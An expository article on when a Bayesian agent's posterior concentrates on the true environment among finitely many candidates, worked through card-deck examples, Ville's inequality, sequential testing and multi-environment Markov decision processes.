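# When a Bayesian agent's beliefs settle on the true environment among finitely many candidates

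## The agent, its candidate environments and its posterior

Bayesian learning over a finite set of environments is a mathematical model of an agent that learns about its environment by acting in it. The agent starts with a list of fully specified hypotheses, one of which is true, and gives each a probability. The hypotheses might be two demand curves a shop might face, or a few possible compositions of a deck of cards. After each action, the agent observes the result and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Versions of the model appear in statistics, control engineering, economics and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act from rewards).

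The probability of the true hypothesis goes to one if the agent only watches independent draws from a fixed source and the hypotheses differ about that source. This is harder to guarantee when the agent acts, because its choices determine which data it gets, and it can choose actions that give it no further evidence to tell the hypotheses apart.

### The set-up

The agent has a finite list of *candidate environments*. For every history $h$ and action $a$, a candidate environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o \mid h, a)$ of each possible next observation $o$, with no free parameters left to fit. An observation is whatever comes back after an action, such as a new state, a reward or a sale. One candidate, $\mu$, is the *true environment*, which generates the observations. Every other candidate is a *rival*.

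The *prior* $w_0$ gives every candidate a positive probability. The exact values matter much less than their being positive. A candidate with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, so the agent could never come to believe in it even if it were the true environment.

At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ using its *policy* $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the history so far. The true environment then produces an observation $o_t$, and the history becomes $h_t = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$. The policy may depend on the agent's current beliefs, since those are a function of the history. A candidate's probabilities can depend on everything that has happened since the start, so situations need not recur.

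### Bayes' rule in odds form

A candidate and a policy together fix the probability of any history. It is a product with two factors per step:

$$\nu^\pi(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\nu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by this probability and rescales so that the results sum to one. This gives the *posterior* $w_t(\nu)$. The rescaling is a nuisance to carry around, and it disappears if one looks at ratios. Write $R_t(\nu) = w_t(\nu)/w_t(\mu)$ for the *posterior odds* of a rival against the truth. Then

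$$R_t(\nu) = \frac{w_0(\nu)}{w_0(\mu)} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\nu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}{\mu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)}.$$

Posterior odds are prior odds times a product of likelihood ratios, one for each observation. The policy has dropped out. Its factors $\pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})$ were the same for every candidate, so they cancelled, and the agent learns nothing from the bare fact that it chose an action. (The agent itself can't compute $R_t$, because it doesn't know which candidate is $\mu$. It can compute the ratio for any pair of candidates, and one of those pairs is the relevant one.)

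The cancellation relies on the agent choosing its actions without knowing which environment is true. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what goes wrong if an agent ignores this. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box, and a program learns a model of boxes and actions from the expert's behaviour. The program then has to open a box without the expert's knowledge. Its model assigns probability 1/2 to opening each box, so it picks one at random. If it then conditions on that pick as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, whichever that was. Leaving the action's probability out of the update, as in the formula above, avoids this error and keeps the belief at 1/2 until the box is open.

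When the agent watches someone better informed act, it should factor the probability of that person's action under each candidate environment into its posterior, because the choice is evidence about which environment is the true one. When the agent itself acts, it should update only on the effects of its action. Its actions still determine which effects it sees, so it never learns what is in a box it doesn't open.

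*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies decision processes with several possible transition rules and includes a worked example of a belief update. A player has one of two possible three-card decks. Deck 1 has two cards of type 1 and one of type 2, and deck 2 has one of type 1 and two of type 2. Before drawing a card, the player assigns probability 1/4 to deck 1 and 3/4 to deck 2.

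- A card of type 2 has probability 1/3 under deck 1 and 2/3 under deck 2. The posterior of deck 2 is $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{3}$ divided by $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3}$, which is 6/7.
- A card of type 1 reverses the two likelihoods, and the posterior of deck 2 falls to 3/5.

This calculation is easy to do mentally using odds. The player starts at 3 to 1 for deck 2. A type 2 card doubles the odds to 6 to 1, and a type 1 card halves them to 3 to 2.

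An update can leave an agent less sure than before even when its leading candidate is correct, as in the second case. The entropy of the belief, a standard measure of uncertainty, never increases on average but can increase in a single update, although Bordais and Raskin describe it as never increasing. The move from 3/4 to 3/5 raises the entropy from 0.56 to 0.67 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Averaged over both cards, using the player's own probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12 for drawing them, entropy falls from 0.56 to 0.52 nats.

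### Two measures of how much an observation can tell

How fast a rival's odds shrink depends on how differently the two candidates predict. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth from one observation. For a given history and action it is

$$D(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_o \mu(o) \ln \frac{\mu(o)}{\nu(o)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two candidates give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If deck 2 is the true one, two draws in three double the odds against the rival and one draw in three halves them, so the divergence is $\frac{2}{3}\ln 2 - \frac{1}{3}\ln 2 = \frac{1}{3}\ln 2$, about 0.23 nats. For repeated independent observations, the log odds of the truth follow a random walk whose average step is this divergence, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent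 Harm from an Agent?*, a paper on probabilistic safety guarantees for AI systems. When the agent acts, the average step depends on the history and the action, and it is zero whenever the two candidates give the same probabilities for what the agent will observe next.

If deck 2 is still the truth but the rival is a deck that contains only type 2 cards, one draw in three on average yields a type 1 card, which is impossible under the rival. Drawing one is a *revealing observation*, which takes the rival's probability to exactly zero. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, even though the agent may well draw several cards before a revealing one turns up. If instead the all-2 deck is true and deck 2 is the rival, the divergence is only $\ln\frac{3}{2}$, about 0.41 nats, because no single card can rule the rival out.

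A second measure behaves better here. The *affinity* of two candidates is

$$\rho(\mu,\nu) = \sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}.$$

The affinity equals 1 when the candidates agree, is smaller when they differ, and reaches 0 only if no observation is possible under both. It doesn't depend on which candidate is true. Decks 1 and 2 have affinity $2\sqrt{2/9}$, about 0.94; deck 2 and the all-2 deck have affinity $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82.

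The square root is useful because the average of $\sqrt{\nu(o)/\mu(o)}$ under the truth is $\rho$. Each observation therefore multiplies the square root of the rival's odds by $\rho$ on average, and this average decays exponentially if affinities below 1 keep occurring. The divergence and the affinity satisfy $D(\mu\|\nu) \ge -2\ln\rho$. For decks 1 and 2, the right-hand side is 0.12, about half the divergence.

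### What "settling on the truth" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things.

1. The posterior of the true environment tends to one, with probability one. This is *concentration*. It concerns the infinite future and by itself gives no date.
2. The posterior passes a threshold, say 0.99, by some definite time with high probability, say 95 per cent. This version comes with a count of observations, and it tolerates a small chance of failure.
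3. The agent's predictions become correct: the probabilities it computes for the next observation, averaged over its posterior, approach those of the true environment.

The first implies the third, but the third doesn't imply the first. For example, a card player who never draws only gets observations that have the same probability under both decks. The player's predictions are therefore perfect, but the posterior of deck 2 stays at 3/4 forever. The player's probability of getting a type 2 card if they drew also stays at 7/12, when the correct value is 2/3.

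Correct predictions in this limited sense come nearly free. Let $\xi$ be the agent's mixture, the prior-weighted average of all the candidates. Since $\mu$ is one of the terms in that average, $\xi$ gives every history at least $w_0(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The log-likelihood ratio of $\mu$ against $\xi$ can therefore never exceed $\ln(1/w_0(\mu))$, however long the history. Take averages and split the total into single steps, and the result is a budget, which Leike derives for sequence prediction and which carries over to a fixed policy because the action factors cancel:

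$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[D(\mu\,\|\,\xi)\text{ at step } t\big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_0(\mu)}.$$

If the player gives the true environment a prior weight of 3/4, its prediction errors over the whole infinite future add up to at most 0.29 nats, compared with 1.39 nats for a weight of 1/4. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. With the 3/4 prior, the player predicts the first draw from deck 2 at 7/12, which adds about 0.015 nats to the total.

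Leike also proves the stronger result that, whatever policy the agent follows, its estimate of the future reward from that policy converges to the right value. The agent learns what its own behaviour leads to, but may stay wrong about the actions it never takes, including some that would have brought more reward.

A forecaster can also guess as well as someone who knows the true probabilities without ever learning them. If each symbol is 1 with probability 1/3 and the forecaster always estimates that probability as 1/4, both will always bet on 0 and make the same mistakes.

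### What holds under every policy

Two facts need no assumption about how the agent behaves, or about whether the candidates differ anywhere it goes. Both follow from one calculation.

Fix a history and an action. Under the truth, observation $o$ arrives with probability $\mu(o)$ and multiplies the rival's odds by $\nu(o)/\mu(o)$. The average multiplier is

$$\sum_{o:\,\mu(o)>0} \mu(o)\,\frac{\nu(o)}{\mu(o)} \;=\; \sum_{o:\,\mu(o)>0} \nu(o) \;\le\; 1.$$

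This holds for each action separately, so it holds for whatever mixture of actions the policy uses. A *martingale* is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals the present value. In a *supermartingale*, that expected value is at most the present value. So a rival's odds form a non-negative supermartingale under the true environment.

Usually the inequality is an equality. If deck 2 is true, deck 1 starts with odds of 1/3. After one draw, its odds are 1/6 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 1/3. The inequality is strict, making the odds a supermartingale but not a martingale, when the rival gives some probability to observations that cannot occur in the true environment. For example, if the all-2 deck is true and deck 2 is the rival, every draw is a type 2 card and multiplies the rival's odds by 2/3.

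The odds of deck 1 can stay constant on average while the agent learns because their distribution is very lopsided. After 100 draws from deck 2, the typical odds are around $3 \times 10^{-11}$, but the mean is still exactly 1/3 because the odds are enormous in a few extremely unlikely runs. Those runs can't dominate the logarithm of the odds in the same way, and it drifts steadily down at the rate of the KL divergence.

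#### Beliefs always converge to something

A non-negative supermartingale has a finite limit with probability one, a theorem of Joseph Doob's that *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) states in this form. The idea of the proof is financial. Treat the odds as the price of a share, choose two levels, and buy whenever the price is below the lower one and sell once it is above the upper one. If the price kept swinging between the levels, this would make money without end. But nobody can expect to profit from holding something whose expected change is never positive. So the price crosses any such gap only finitely often, and a non-negative price that neither oscillates nor runs off to infinity must converge. (A supermartingale that can't go below zero can't run off to infinity either, except with probability zero.)

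With finitely many rivals, all of their odds converge together. The posterior of the truth is $1/(1 + \sum_\nu R_t(\nu))$, where the sum runs over the rivals, so it also converges. Its limit is strictly positive, so the agent never becomes certain of a falsehood. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) proves the same convergence for a seller who is unsure between two demand curves, whatever pricing policy the seller uses. The seller's posterior can converge to a limit strictly between zero and one, so the theorem doesn't rule out permanent doubt.

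#### The truth is rarely far behind

The second fact limits how badly luck can mislead the agent along the way. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives for any level $c > 0$

$$P_\mu\big(R_t(\nu) \ge c \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; \frac{R_0(\nu)}{c}.$$

*SCARCE* (2026) gives the full proof, which is short. We follow the odds until they first reach $c$ or until a deadline $N$, whichever comes first. Stopping early can't raise the average of a supermartingale, so the average stopped value is at most $R_0$. The stopped value is at least $c$ on the runs that reached $c$ and at least zero on the others, so $c$ times the probability of reaching $c$ by the deadline is at most $R_0$. Letting $N$ go to infinity gives the same bound for the probability of ever reaching $c$.

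*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a gambling version of the bound, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. The bound covers the whole infinite run, so it holds no matter when the agent looks at its posterior or why it stops.

For the cards, this probability can be calculated exactly. Suppose deck 2 is true and deck 1 starts with odds of 1/3. Ville's bound on the probability that deck 1's odds ever reach at least $c = 1$ is 1/3. Each draw doubles these odds with probability 1/3 and halves them otherwise, so to reach at least 1 they must at some point be two doublings above the start. A random walk with these probabilities gets there with probability $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. The bound is higher than this because the odds jump from 2/3 to 4/3 without ever equalling 1, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues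 (2022) call overshoot in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. At $c = 4/3$, the bound is 1/4, which is exact.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same inequality to the reciprocal of the truth's posterior, which is also a supermartingale. They conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. For a player with prior 3/4 on the right deck and $\delta = 0.05$, the posterior always stays above 0.0375 with probability at least 95 per cent. The reciprocal equals the rivals' total odds plus 1, and applying the inequality to the odds alone lowers the bound on the probability of falling below 0.0375 from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

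No bound of this general form can be much tighter, as an example from the same paper shows. The first observation is a 1 with probability $\delta$ under the true environment and with certainty under the rival. After that, both candidates predict fair coin flips. Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and the agent starts with even odds. With probability 0.9 it sees a 0, which rules out the rival. Otherwise it sees a 1, and the odds in favor of the rival rise to 10 and stay there, because the coin flips carry no information. The probability of reaching 10 is therefore 0.1, exactly Ville's bound, and when this happens the agent's posterior on the true environment stays at 1/11 permanently.

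Ville's inequality can also start from the middle of a history, with the current odds in place of the prior odds. If a rival's odds against the truth are one in a thousand at that point, the chance that it ever becomes as probable as the truth is at most one in a thousand, whatever the agent does next. Call a rival *effectively eliminated* when its posterior probability falls below some small threshold that the agent has chosen, without reaching zero. This bound connects the second sense of settling to the first. Suppose that for every threshold and every positive failure probability, there is a time by which the agent has pushed all rivals below the threshold with at most that chance of failure. Rivals with such low odds almost never recover, and their odds must converge, so the limit is zero and the posterior of the truth tends to one. A proof of concentration therefore only has to show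 that the agent's policy keeps producing enough informative observations to push the rivals below each threshold.

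## Drawing cards from an unknown deck

Learning is simplest when the agent repeats a single action and every result is an independent draw from the same source. The agent then decides only when to stop, and stopping doesn't change what the earlier draws mean. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such card games, one in which the player can reach certainty and another in which the player can only approach it.

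### A missing card and a duplicate card

Someone removes one card from a standard 52-card deck, and the player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and shuffle it back in as often as they like before making a single guess. The player loses if they guess wrong or never guess. There are 52 candidate environments, one for each card that could be missing.

Every card that turns up for the first time is a revealing observation, because it is impossible under the candidate in which that card is missing. A card the player has already seen adds no information, since it has probability 1/51 under every remaining candidate. With equal priors, the $52-j$ candidates that remain after $j$ different cards have equal posterior probability. The true candidate's posterior is only 1/2 when one card in the deck has yet to appear, and it rises to 1 when that card does.

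If the player has seen $j$ of the 51 cards, the next draw is a new one with probability $(51-j)/51$, so the average wait for it is $51/(51-j)$ draws. The waits add up to

$$51\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{51}\right) \approx 230.$$

Most of this time goes on the last few cards. The first 26 take about 36 draws on average, and the last one alone takes 51.

In the other game, someone adds a second copy of one card, making 53, and the player has to name the duplicate. The duplicated card has probability 2/53 on each draw, and every other card has probability 1/53. Each time a card is drawn, the odds that it is the duplicate double. The first draw therefore raises one candidate's probability from 1/52 to 2/53, and after many draws the best guess is the card that has come up most often. But any card can be drawn whichever one is duplicated, so no candidate's probability ever reaches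 zero or one.

Chatterjee and colleagues call a game *almost-sure winning* if a single strategy wins with probability one in every candidate environment. It is *limit-sure winning* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every candidate. The missing-card game is almost-sure winning: the player draws until 51 different cards have appeared and then names the absent one. (An endless run in which some card never shows up is conceivable, but it has probability zero.)

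The duplicate-card game is only limit-sure winning, which means the player can make the chance of a wrong guess as small as they like by drawing more cards, but can't make it zero. Any strategy that ever wins must guess after some finite sequence of draws. That sequence has positive probability under all 52 candidates, and the guess is wrong under 51 of them.

These definitions require success in every candidate and don't use a prior. Bordais and Raskin show that averaging over a prior gives the same classification, as long as every candidate has positive weight. If the smallest weight is $d$ and the average chance of failure is at most $d\varepsilon$, the chance of failure in each candidate is at most $\varepsilon$.

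The posterior probability of the true candidate converges to one in both games. In the game with a missing card, it reaches one at some finite, random time, while in the game with a duplicate it keeps approaching one without reaching it.

### Two candidates, worked exactly

The three-card decks from the previous section show how evidence accumulates when no draw can rule out either deck. A type 2 card has probability 2/3 under deck 2 and 1/3 under deck 1. Suppose deck 2 is the true one and the player starts from even odds. Let the *lead* $L$ be the number of type 2 cards drawn minus the number of type 1 cards. Each type 2 card doubles the odds in favour of deck 2 and each type 1 card halves them, so the odds are $2^L$.

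The player's posterior depends on how many more type 2 cards than type 1 cards have been drawn, not on the total number of draws. Seven type 2 cards in a row give the same posterior, 128/129, as 507 type 2 cards and 500 type 1 cards.

The player needs a lead of seven to reach odds of 99 to 1, since a lead of six gives 64 to 1 and a lead of seven gives 128 to 1. The lead grows by $\frac23 - \frac13 = \frac13$ per draw on average. By Wald's identity, the average lead when the player stops equals this growth rate times the average number of draws. The player always stops at a lead of seven, so the average number of draws is $7 \div \frac13 = 21$.

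The calculation in nats agrees: $\ln 128$ divided by the KL divergence of 0.231 nats per draw is again 21. (Starting from $\ln 99$ gives 19.9, which is slightly too low because the odds can't stop at exactly 99.)

Individual runs vary a lot around this average, with a standard deviation of about 13 draws. About half of all runs reach that point within 17 draws, and about one in ten needs more than 37.

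The player could also be unlucky and see the wrong deck take a lead of seven. Let $x$ be the probability that the lead ever falls one below its current value. Either the next card is of type 1, with probability 1/3, or it is of type 2 and the lead must then fall by two:

$$x = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 x^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and 1/2 is the right one because the lead drifts upward. For deck 1 to get seven ahead, the lead has to make seven such falls. The probability that this ever happens, even if the player draws forever, is $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$.

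Ville's inequality bounds the chance that deck 1 ever reaches 99 to 1 by 1/99. The difference is due to overshoot, and de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give an exact accounting of it. For odds that start at 1, they show that four non-negative quantities add up to 1:

- the threshold times the probability of crossing it;
- the average overshoot, counted as zero on runs that never cross;
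- the total average decrease in the odds before crossing;
- the average value left on runs that never cross.

For the three-card decks, the threshold term is 99/128. The overshoot term is 29/128, because in one run out of 128 the odds reach 128, which is 29 above the threshold. The other two terms are zero.

In the missing-card example, a rival's odds stay at 1 until a revealing observation takes them to zero. They can never reach 99, so the probability of crossing is zero, and the whole sum in the same identity is average decrease. Ville's bound is still 1/99, although the player can't be misled.

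The stopping rule so far has counted only the true deck's lead, but a real player doesn't know which deck is true and would stop as soon as either one is seven ahead. This is an instance of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps sampling until the log-likelihood ratio leaves a fixed interval. The chance of stopping with the wrong deck ahead is then 1/129, which equals the posterior probability the player still gives to the trailing deck. The average number of draws is 20.7.

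Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true (recounted in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The saving is large here, since a player who fixes the number of draws in advance and then names the leading deck needs 51 draws to be as reliable.

### Rates for independent draws

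The same reasoning works for any two candidates that predict independent draws from fixed distributions. The log of the rival's odds is again a random walk with average step $-D(\mu\|\nu)$, so by the law of large numbers,

$$\frac1n \ln R_n(\nu) \;\longrightarrow\; -D(\mu\,\|\,\nu) \quad\text{with probability one.}$$

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) shows that the information in independent observations adds up, so the KL divergence for $n$ draws is $n$ times the divergence for one. If the divergence is infinite, as with the missing card, a revealing observation eventually takes the odds to zero.

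The prior only sets the starting point of this walk. To reach odds of $c$ to 1 in favour of the truth, the agent needs about

$$\frac{\ln c + \ln\big(w_0(\nu)/w_0(\mu)\big)}{D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)}$$

observations, so a bad prior costs only its logarithm. If the card player gives the true deck a prior of 1/4, the required lead rises from seven to nine and the average wait from 21 draws to 27. A prior of one in a million raises the wait to 81. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009) has a formula of the same form for several hypotheses, with the prior inside the logarithm, which becomes accurate as the permitted error shrinks.

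#### Why errors fall more slowly than the odds

If the player draws a fixed number of cards and then names the more probable deck, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks much more slowly than the rival's odds as that number increases.

The affinity gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer. The player names the rival only if its odds, and hence their square root, are at least 1. The average of that square root after $n$ draws is $\sqrt{R_0}\,\rho^n$, and the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least 1 can't exceed its average. So the player answers wrongly with probability at most $\sqrt{R_0}\,\rho^n$.

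Other powers of the odds work in the same way, and the best choice gives the *Chernoff information*, named after Herman Chernoff:

$$C(\mu,\nu) = -\ln \min_{0 \le s \le 1} \sum_o \mu(o)^{1-s}\,\nu(o)^s.$$

The affinity is the sum at $s = \frac12$. This is the best power for the three-card decks because they mirror each other, so their Chernoff information is $-\ln 0.943$, or about 0.059 nats. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, summarize the classical results. Chernoff proved in 1952 that the Bayes error, the chance of a wrong answer averaged over the prior, decays exponentially at this rate whatever the prior is. In 1968 Bradley Efron and Donald Truax refined the estimate to

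$$\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\,e^{-nC},$$

in which the prior affects only the constant $K$. (Their smooth formula needs some adjustment for card counts, which move in whole steps.)

For the three-card decks, the Chernoff information is only about a quarter of the KL divergence. After 99 draws the average lead is 33, which gives odds of more than eight billion to one in favour of the true deck. But the probability that the wrong deck is ahead at that point is about 3 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from runs in which the two types come up almost equally often. The odds in a typical run are therefore a poor guide to how often the method fails.

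For two normal distributions with unit variance and means $\delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/2$ and the Chernoff information is $\delta^2/8$, exactly a quarter as large. Both are proportional to $\delta^2$, so halving the distance between the means quadruples the number of observations needed to tell the two candidates apart.

### Many similar rivals

In the duplicate-card game, the true candidate has 51 rivals, each hard to distinguish from it. Suppose the queen of hearts is the duplicate, and the rival candidate has the seven of clubs duplicated instead. Of the 53 cards in the deck, 50 have the same probability under both candidates, so only the other 3, two queens of hearts and one seven of clubs, help distinguish them.

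When one of the relevant cards comes up, it is the queen with probability 2/3 and the seven with probability 1/3. The comparison is therefore the three-card game with 50 blanks added to the deck. Reaching 99 to 1 against this one rival takes $53/3$ times as many draws on average as in the three-card game, or $7 \times 53 = 371$.

For the posterior to reach 0.99, however, the combined odds of all 51 rivals must fall to 1/99. A rival whose card has come up unusually often by chance can keep the total above 1/99 long after most of the others have become negligible.

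The best guess is wrong only if at least one rival is as probable as the truth, so with equal priors the chance of a wrong guess is at most the sum of the affinity bounds for the 51 rivals, $51\rho^n$. The affinity $\rho$ here is $(50 + 2\sqrt2)/53$, about 0.9968, and the sum falls below 1 per cent at 2,633 draws. With a single rival, 1,421 draws would be enough. The other 50 rivals less than double the number of draws because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of rivals, as it does on the logarithm of the prior.

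The table gives the same calculation for all three decks.

| Deck | Rivals | KL divergence per draw (nats) | Chernoff information per draw (nats) | Draws sufficient for an error below 1% | Can a draw rule out a rival? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three cards | 1 | 0.231 | 0.059 | 79 | No |
| Missing card | 51 | infinite | 0.020 | 432 | Yes |
| Duplicate card | 51 | 0.013 | 0.0032 | 2,633 | No |

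The bound is somewhat loose. It gives 79 draws for the three-card decks, but only 47 are needed. For the missing card, the affinity $\rho$ is 50/51, which is also the probability that a single draw fails to rule out a given rival. So $51\rho^n$ is exactly the average number of rivals left after $n$ draws. The KL divergence is infinite, so it can't be used to estimate how many draws it takes to rule them out, but the Chernoff information can.

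Having a candidate similar to the true deck slows learning far more than having many candidates. Suppose we add a third candidate to the three-card problem, a five-card deck with three cards of type 2, so that the probability of drawing a type 2 card is 0.6 instead of the true 2/3. The divergence from this candidate is 0.0095 nats, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 against it takes about 485 draws, compared with 21 for deck 1.

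*Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) states that, for any finite set of candidates, the error decays at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information of any pair. *Information from coincidences* (2026) explains why. The total error is at most the sum of the errors for each pair, and the pair whose error decays most slowly eventually dominates that sum. The total error also can't decay faster than the error in telling that pair apart. Because the rate describes the error averaged over the prior, this pair need not include the true candidate.

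Deciding when to stop is also harder with many candidates. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe finding an exactly optimal rule as daunting, but a simple rule comes very close. The agent keeps sampling until one candidate is ahead of every other candidate by a set margin, which may differ from pair to pair. Lorden showed in 1977 that, with carefully chosen margins, the average number of observations exceeds the minimum by an amount that goes to zero as the permitted errors do. In the duplicate-card game with equal margins, the agent draws until one card's count exceeds every other card's count by a set amount.

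### Doob's consistency theorem

A Bayesian's beliefs settle on the truth in such problems. This is a special case of a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. Suppose the true parameter is drawn at random from the agent's prior, the observations are independent draws given that parameter, and different parameters always give different distributions. Then, under mild technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter with probability one.

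The proof first takes probabilities under the agent's own mixture of all the candidates. Under this mixture, the posterior probability of any set of parameters is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it converges. Its limit is the probability the agent would give that set after seeing the whole infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines the parameter, because its long-run frequencies determine the distribution and each distribution belongs to only one parameter. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains the true parameter and 0 otherwise.

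The rule that recovers the parameter from the infinite data must be measurable, meaning regular enough for probability theory to handle. Most of Miller's work goes into proving this, which requires a deep result from set theory for general parameter spaces.

The theorem guarantees success only for a set of parameters with prior probability one, which is a well-known weakness. It gives no way to check whether a particular parameter belongs to that set, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. In an extreme case that Miller mentions, the prior puts all its weight on a single point. The theorem still holds, but the agent learns the truth only if the true parameter is that point. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the guaranteed set very large, at least when the parameters are finite-dimensional. With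 infinitely many dimensions, many parameters can fall outside the set even under a prior that looks sensible.

These problems don't arise when finitely many candidates all have positive prior probability. A set with prior probability one must then contain every candidate. For example, if the posterior failed to concentrate on the true deck for even one of 52 equally likely decks, the decks for which it succeeded would have total prior probability at most 51/52. Measurability isn't a problem either, because the agent can identify the true candidate by comparing the observed frequencies with a finite list.

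The finite case doesn't need Doob's theorem. Each rival's log odds against the true candidate fall at the rate of its KL divergence, which is positive because the candidates differ. Each rival's probability therefore tends to zero, and because there are finitely many rivals, their total probability does too. If two candidates gave every card the same probability, the odds between them would stay at their prior value. An agent with only one action can check for this before it starts. When there are several actions, two candidates may agree about some and differ about others, so whether the agent learns which candidate is true depends on the actions it takes.

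## A decision process with several possible transition rules

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an agent that sees the current state $s$ of its world and picks an action $a$. The probability of each next state $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. A *multiple-environment Markov decision process* has finite sets of states and actions, but several possible transition rules. Each rule is a candidate environment $\nu$, which gives the probability $\nu(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The same rule applies throughout, but the agent never observes which one it is.

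The agent observes the next state, so the odds between two candidates change only when the candidates give that state different probabilities. A *distinguishing state-action pair* is a state and action for which at least two candidates give different probabilities for the next state. An *informative visit* is one occasion on which the agent is in the state of such a pair and takes the pair's action.

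In the three-card game, drawing a card is an informative visit. Bordais and Raskin use a version where each draw has a fixed probability of forcing a guess, so the player doesn't fully control the number of visits.

Because the lists are finite, there is a distinguishing pair at which two candidates are hardest to tell apart. Every informative visit therefore gives at least a fixed amount of evidence about some rival, so we can state how many visits are enough without knowing anything about the policy.

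### One policy for several environments

Raskin and Sankur introduced the model in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2018, first appeared in 2014). One of their examples is a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients when doctors can't tell which population a patient belongs to. The treatment can change with the patient's responses. Raskin and Sankur look for a single policy that does well in both environments, and they don't use a prior.

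Chatterjee and colleagues extended the analysis of near-certain success from two environments to any finite number. Bordais and Raskin then studied the version with a prior and showed that the best value the player can guarantee in every environment equals the player's optimal value under the least favorable prior. Suppose the player of the three-card game must guess after a single draw. Naming the deck that matches the card wins with probability 2/3 under either deck. The optimal value under an even prior is also 2/3, and no prior gives less. With a prior of 3/4 on deck 2, the player should name deck 2 whatever the card is, and wins with probability 3/4.

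Newer papers also hide part of the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) treats the choice of environment as part of the hidden state and lets an adversary choose the starting belief. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a separate belief about the hidden state for each candidate and rules out any candidate that could not have produced the observations. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) includes a case in which the candidates differ only in how likely each observation is, and every state can produce the same observations under all of them, so no revealing observation is possible. With hidden states, a visit to a place where the transition rules differ may also not show up in the observations, so the number of visits no longer measures evidence. The results below are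 for visible states.

### How long the visits take

Raskin and Sankur show how an agent can learn in a *double end-component*. This is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other, in both environments. Suppose it contains a distinguishing pair $(s,a)$, and the move to $s'$ has probability $d_1$ in one environment and $d_2$ in the other. The agent wanders at random until it reaches $s$, takes $a$, notes whether it lands in $s'$, and repeats this $K$ times. It then picks the environment whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ for

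$$K = \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{(d_2-d_1)^2}.$$

For the three-card decks the gap $d_2-d_1$ is 1/3, so an error below 1 per cent takes 83 draws by this formula. (The exact requirement is 47.)

Raskin and Sankur convert visits into time by multiplying the number of visits by $T(s)$, the expected number of steps to get back to $s$ from the worst starting point. If the agent returns once every 50 steps, 83 visits take about 4,150 steps. $T(s)$ can be very large for an agent that wanders at random. For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms, each with two doors, where the wrong door leads back to the start. An agent that chooses at random takes about two million steps on average to get through, while one that knows the right doors needs 20. Raskin and Sankur point out that the agent can't in general compute the fastest route to $s$, because the route may depend on which environment is true.

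With more than two candidates, sampling one move may only narrow the list. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the candidates into those that give the move the same probability as a reference candidate and those that don't. Sampling identifies the right group with high probability, and the agent then has to distinguish between the candidates within it.

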